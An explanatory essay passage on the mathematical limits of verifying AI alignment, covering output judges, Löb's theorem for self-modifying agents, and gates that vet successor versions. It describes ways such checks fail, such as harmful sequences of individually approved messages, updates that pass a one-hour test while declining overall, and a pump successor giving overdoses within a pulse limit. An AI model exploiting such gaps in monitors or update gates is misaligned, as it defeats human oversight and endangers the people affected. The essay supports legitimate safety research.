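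Melo and colleagues also argue that alignment becomes decidable if an AI always stops, but this also requires a limit on the size of its inputs. A program that takes an even number greater than 2 and reports whether it is the sum of two primes always stops, but whether it ever outputs "no" is Goldbach's conjecture again. If every input has L bits, the question is decidable, because one can run the AI on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to each output. However, a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 6,272 bits, which gives about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible inputs, so nobody could ever finish the check.

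Their more practical suggestion is to run the judge on each output as the AI produces it, and to substitute a harmless standard reply whenever the judge rejects one. This works for any model that always stops, whatever its weights are. It takes extra computation and loses some useful answers. It also requires the judge itself, which is a specification of harm that nobody knows how to write in general. Melo and colleagues point out that when an agent calls a language model repeatedly, the judge may approve every message in a sequence that does harm as a whole, and the agent may never finish unless something forces it to stop.

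The reply from design is convincing for systems that people write by hand. A programmer who gets stuck on a proof can change the program, for example by correcting the faulty midpoint calculation in binary search. Training changes a network's weights to improve its performance, whether or not this makes a proof harder. Rice's theorem doesn't forbid a proof about the finished network, which is one particular program, but there may be no proof short enough to find. Developers can filter the network's outputs, train it to be easier to verify and accept lower accuracy, or try to turn what it has learned into ordinary code. Each option gives up some of the reasons for training a network.

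Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that Melo and colleagues' approach covers only one finite machine at a time. An AI that modifies itself might take on any finite configuration, and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can confirm every statement that is true of all finite structures. This is a fair objection to guarantees about an AI with no limits on what it may become. But an AI on a given set of computers can reach only some configurations, and its designers can forbid any change they haven't proved safe.

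### Safe, trusted and general

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the qualities in their title. They define them as follows:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

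The proof resembles Turing's. In its simplest version, A is an AI system that always finishes and is asked whether programs stop. The proof uses a program that runs A on the program's own code, loops forever if A answers "stops", and otherwise returns 0. If A answered "stops", A would be wrong, so a safe A never gives that answer. The program therefore returns 0 and stops. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can prove this, but A can never answer "stops". A cannot solve a problem that people can, so it is not an AGI.

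The theorem is correct, but its result depends mostly on its definitions. "Safe" here means truthful, so a system that accurately explained how to make a pathogen would count as safe. The human solution also assumes that A is safe. Without that assumption, people have proved only that if A is safe, the program stops, and A could say that too without contradicting itself.

The definition of AGI is the most demanding, because a system fails it by missing a single problem, even one built around its own answers. People would fail a similar test. Suppose a program asks Alice whether it will stop, and loops forever if she types "yes". Bob can see that a truthful Alice won't type "yes", so the program will stop, but Alice can't truthfully give that answer. Few people would conclude from this that she lacks general intelligence.

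Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern worst cases and that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also show that the difficulty remains when computing time is limited or some error is allowed. For any time limit T, there is a program that people can prove in a few lines won't stop within T steps, while A would need almost T steps to reach the same answer. If A may give probabilities that are wrong by up to 25 percentage points, there is still a program that stops at least 99% of the time but on which A always abstains. They suggest that programs that refer to the AI may not be far-fetched once AI systems have general-purpose capabilities. Still, a system that sometimes answers "don't know" may be safe and very useful, so the theorem doesn't rule out building an AI that acts only on what it can prove.

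### Does every safe system have a proof?

Omohundro defended the plan for provably safe systems by arguing that if a system has a safety property, then by Gödel's completeness theorem a formal proof of that property exists. If so, a designer who couldn't find a proof would know that either they hadn't searched long enough or the system was unsafe.

In 1929, Kurt Gödel proved the completeness theorem for first-order logic, in which statements can refer to all objects of some kind, such as all whole numbers, but not to all sets of them. According to the theorem, a statement that is true in every structure satisfying a list of axioms can be proved from them. A real system is only one such structure. Suppose the heater in the chemical tank never warms the contents by more than 2 degrees a minute, but the engineers' axioms say only that it warms them by at most 10. The real tank stays below 50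 degrees, but the axioms also describe a tank that reaches 57, so the engineers can't prove from them that the temperature stays below 50. Adding the 2-degree limit as an axiom would fix this, but someone would first have to find out that it is true.

No list of true axioms that a computer can recognise, however long, can prove the safety of every program that never performs a certain forbidden action. If such a list existed, one could take any program and alternate between running it and searching for a proof that it is safe. Eventually either the program would perform the action or the search would find a proof. This procedure would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

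Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 provide an example. Consider a program that searches through everything a set of axioms can prove and opens a valve only if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, the valve never opens. But the axioms can't prove this, because doing so would amount to proving their own consistency, which no consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic can do. The standard axioms of arithmetic are usually stated in first-order logic, so Gödel's completeness theorem and his incompleteness theorems both apply to them. Gumbau Mezquita incorrectly suggests that first-order logic is too weak to contain these axioms, which would mean that the two results don't apply to the same system.

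Omohundro's claim does hold for a fully described computer with limited memory, inputs and running time, because a proof can list every possible run, though that proof may be far too long for anyone to write. He also argues that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident, so people should design them together with their proofs. This advice is sensible even if some safe systems have no proof.

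### Löb's theorem

An AI that can rewrite itself or build other AIs raises a different problem, because it has to judge a successor's reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in their 2013 draft on "tiling" agents, meaning agents whose important properties carry over from each version to the next. The problem comes from a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955.

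Let □P mean "the system can prove P". By Löb's theorem, if a system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove □P → P ("if I can prove P, then P is true"), then it can prove P. The proof uses Gödel's methods to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → P ("if L is provable, then P").

1. Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove □L, by checking the proof of L. From L and □L it can derive P. So if L is provable, P is provable too, and the system can prove this: □L → □P.
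2. By assumption, the system can prove □P → P. Together with the first step, this gives □L → P.
3. But □L → P is what L states, so the system has now proved L.
4. It can therefore prove □L, and from this and the second step it gets P.

If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P means that the system can't prove 0 = 1, or in other words that it is consistent. A system that proved this about itself would therefore also prove that 0 = 1. More generally, a system that could prove □P → P for every P would prove every statement. So a consistent system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

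Suppose an agent performs an action only if it can prove that the action is safe, and it is considering building a successor that follows the same rule, with the same axioms but a faster computer. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists this kind of problem among MIRI's research topics as "Vingean reflection". The agent can't predict exactly what the successor will do, because if it could, it wouldn't need the successor. It knows only that the successor will prove each action safe before performing it. To conclude that those actions are safe, the agent must prove, for every possible action, that if the action is provably safe, then it is safe. But by Löb's theorem, an agent that could prove this could also prove that every action is safe, including the harmful ones. A consistent agent therefore can't approve the successor on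 these grounds, even if the successor is an exact copy of itself.

### Ways around the obstacle

One solution is to give the successor weaker axioms. Call ordinary arithmetic T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ with the added axiom that everything T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons with T₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons with T₉. But each generation trusts less than the one before, and after ten generations the agent reasons with T₀ and can't approve a successor like itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found sequences that never end. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes such constructions as "clever" but with "a nonstandard flavor", and offers another construction that replaces ordinary proof with a different notion of when an agent may assert something.

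The same work suggests a simpler approach, in which the successor may think but not act. The successor finds a proof that an action is safe and gives it to the original agent, which checks the proof and performs the action. The original agent doesn't have to believe that all the successor's proofs are sound, because it checks each one. For an AI that modifies itself, this means forbidding changes to some parts of its code, such as the checker. The drawbacks are that the checker can never improve and that every action has to wait for its check.

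Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the obstacle. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies a version of Löb's theorem to programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length. One example is a program that cooperates with another only if it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. When two copies of this program meet, Löb's theorem implies that both will find such a proof if the length limit is large enough, even though each one's cooperation depends on a proof of the other's.

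Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs, and proposes two that don't. Löb's theorem follows from three rules about proof or belief together with self-referential sentences, so any logic that avoids the theorem has to give up or weaken at least one of these.

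An agent could also settle for probabilities. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on this in *Understanding Trust*. They prove that an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it chooses whatever action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Their most realistic version assumes that each modification changes only one of the agent's future choices, and that the agent either judges the value of a future choice as accurately as if it already knew what it would choose, or overestimates it. They compare such accuracy to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

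Demski and colleagues call their results sketches and expect even the next versions to be "woefully unrealistic". The theorem applies to bad goals as well as good ones, since it shows only that the agent has no reason to change. If an agent is confident in each successor but not certain, small risks can add up over thousands of rewrites. Yudkowsky had hoped proof would prevent this.

### Proofs about one successor

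Löb's theorem rules out a general proof that a successor's reasoning is sound, but an agent can still prove facts about a particular successor's behavior. If the successor controls a drug pump, the agent can examine its program and prove that it never sends more than 50 pulses in an hour, without trusting the successor's own proofs.

Such proofs can also carry over to later versions. Suppose a rule requires a program never to exceed the pulse limit and to replace itself only with a program that a fixed checker has accepted as provably obeying the same rule. If the first version obeys the rule and the checker is sound, every later version obeys it too. The agent can prove that a particular successor obeys the rule, but it can't use this argument to prove that all later versions will respect the limit, because it would have to prove that the axioms behind the checker lead only to true conclusions.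 The people who run the system have to assume this, as they do whenever they rely on a proof. The agent can still try to prove that the checker's code applies those axioms correctly.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) notes that a sound gate of this kind never accepts an unsafe successor. A gate that rejected everything would be equally safe, so it also matters how many good successors get through. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate can accept all the updates that improve a system and reject all the others. The proof uses an update that runs the gate on the update's own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The result also holds for gates that make random choices, even if they are allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

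Moser and colleagues show that a perfect gate is possible if it scores each update over a limited time and considers a limited number of proposals, but the score covers only that time. Suppose the gate tests every update for an hour, and each update gains 1 point in the first hour and loses 2 in the second. After ten updates, the tested score has risen by 10, while the total over both hours has fallen by 10. Moser and colleagues prove that such a decline can occur even when every update passes the test.

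A proof about the pump's program avoids this problem because it covers the program's behaviour for as long as it runs. However, it covers only the pulse limit, so a later version that made each pulse longer could give patients too much of the drug without exceeding that limit. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends revisiting the affected proofs whenever a system's changes alter the properties they cover or the assumptions behind them.
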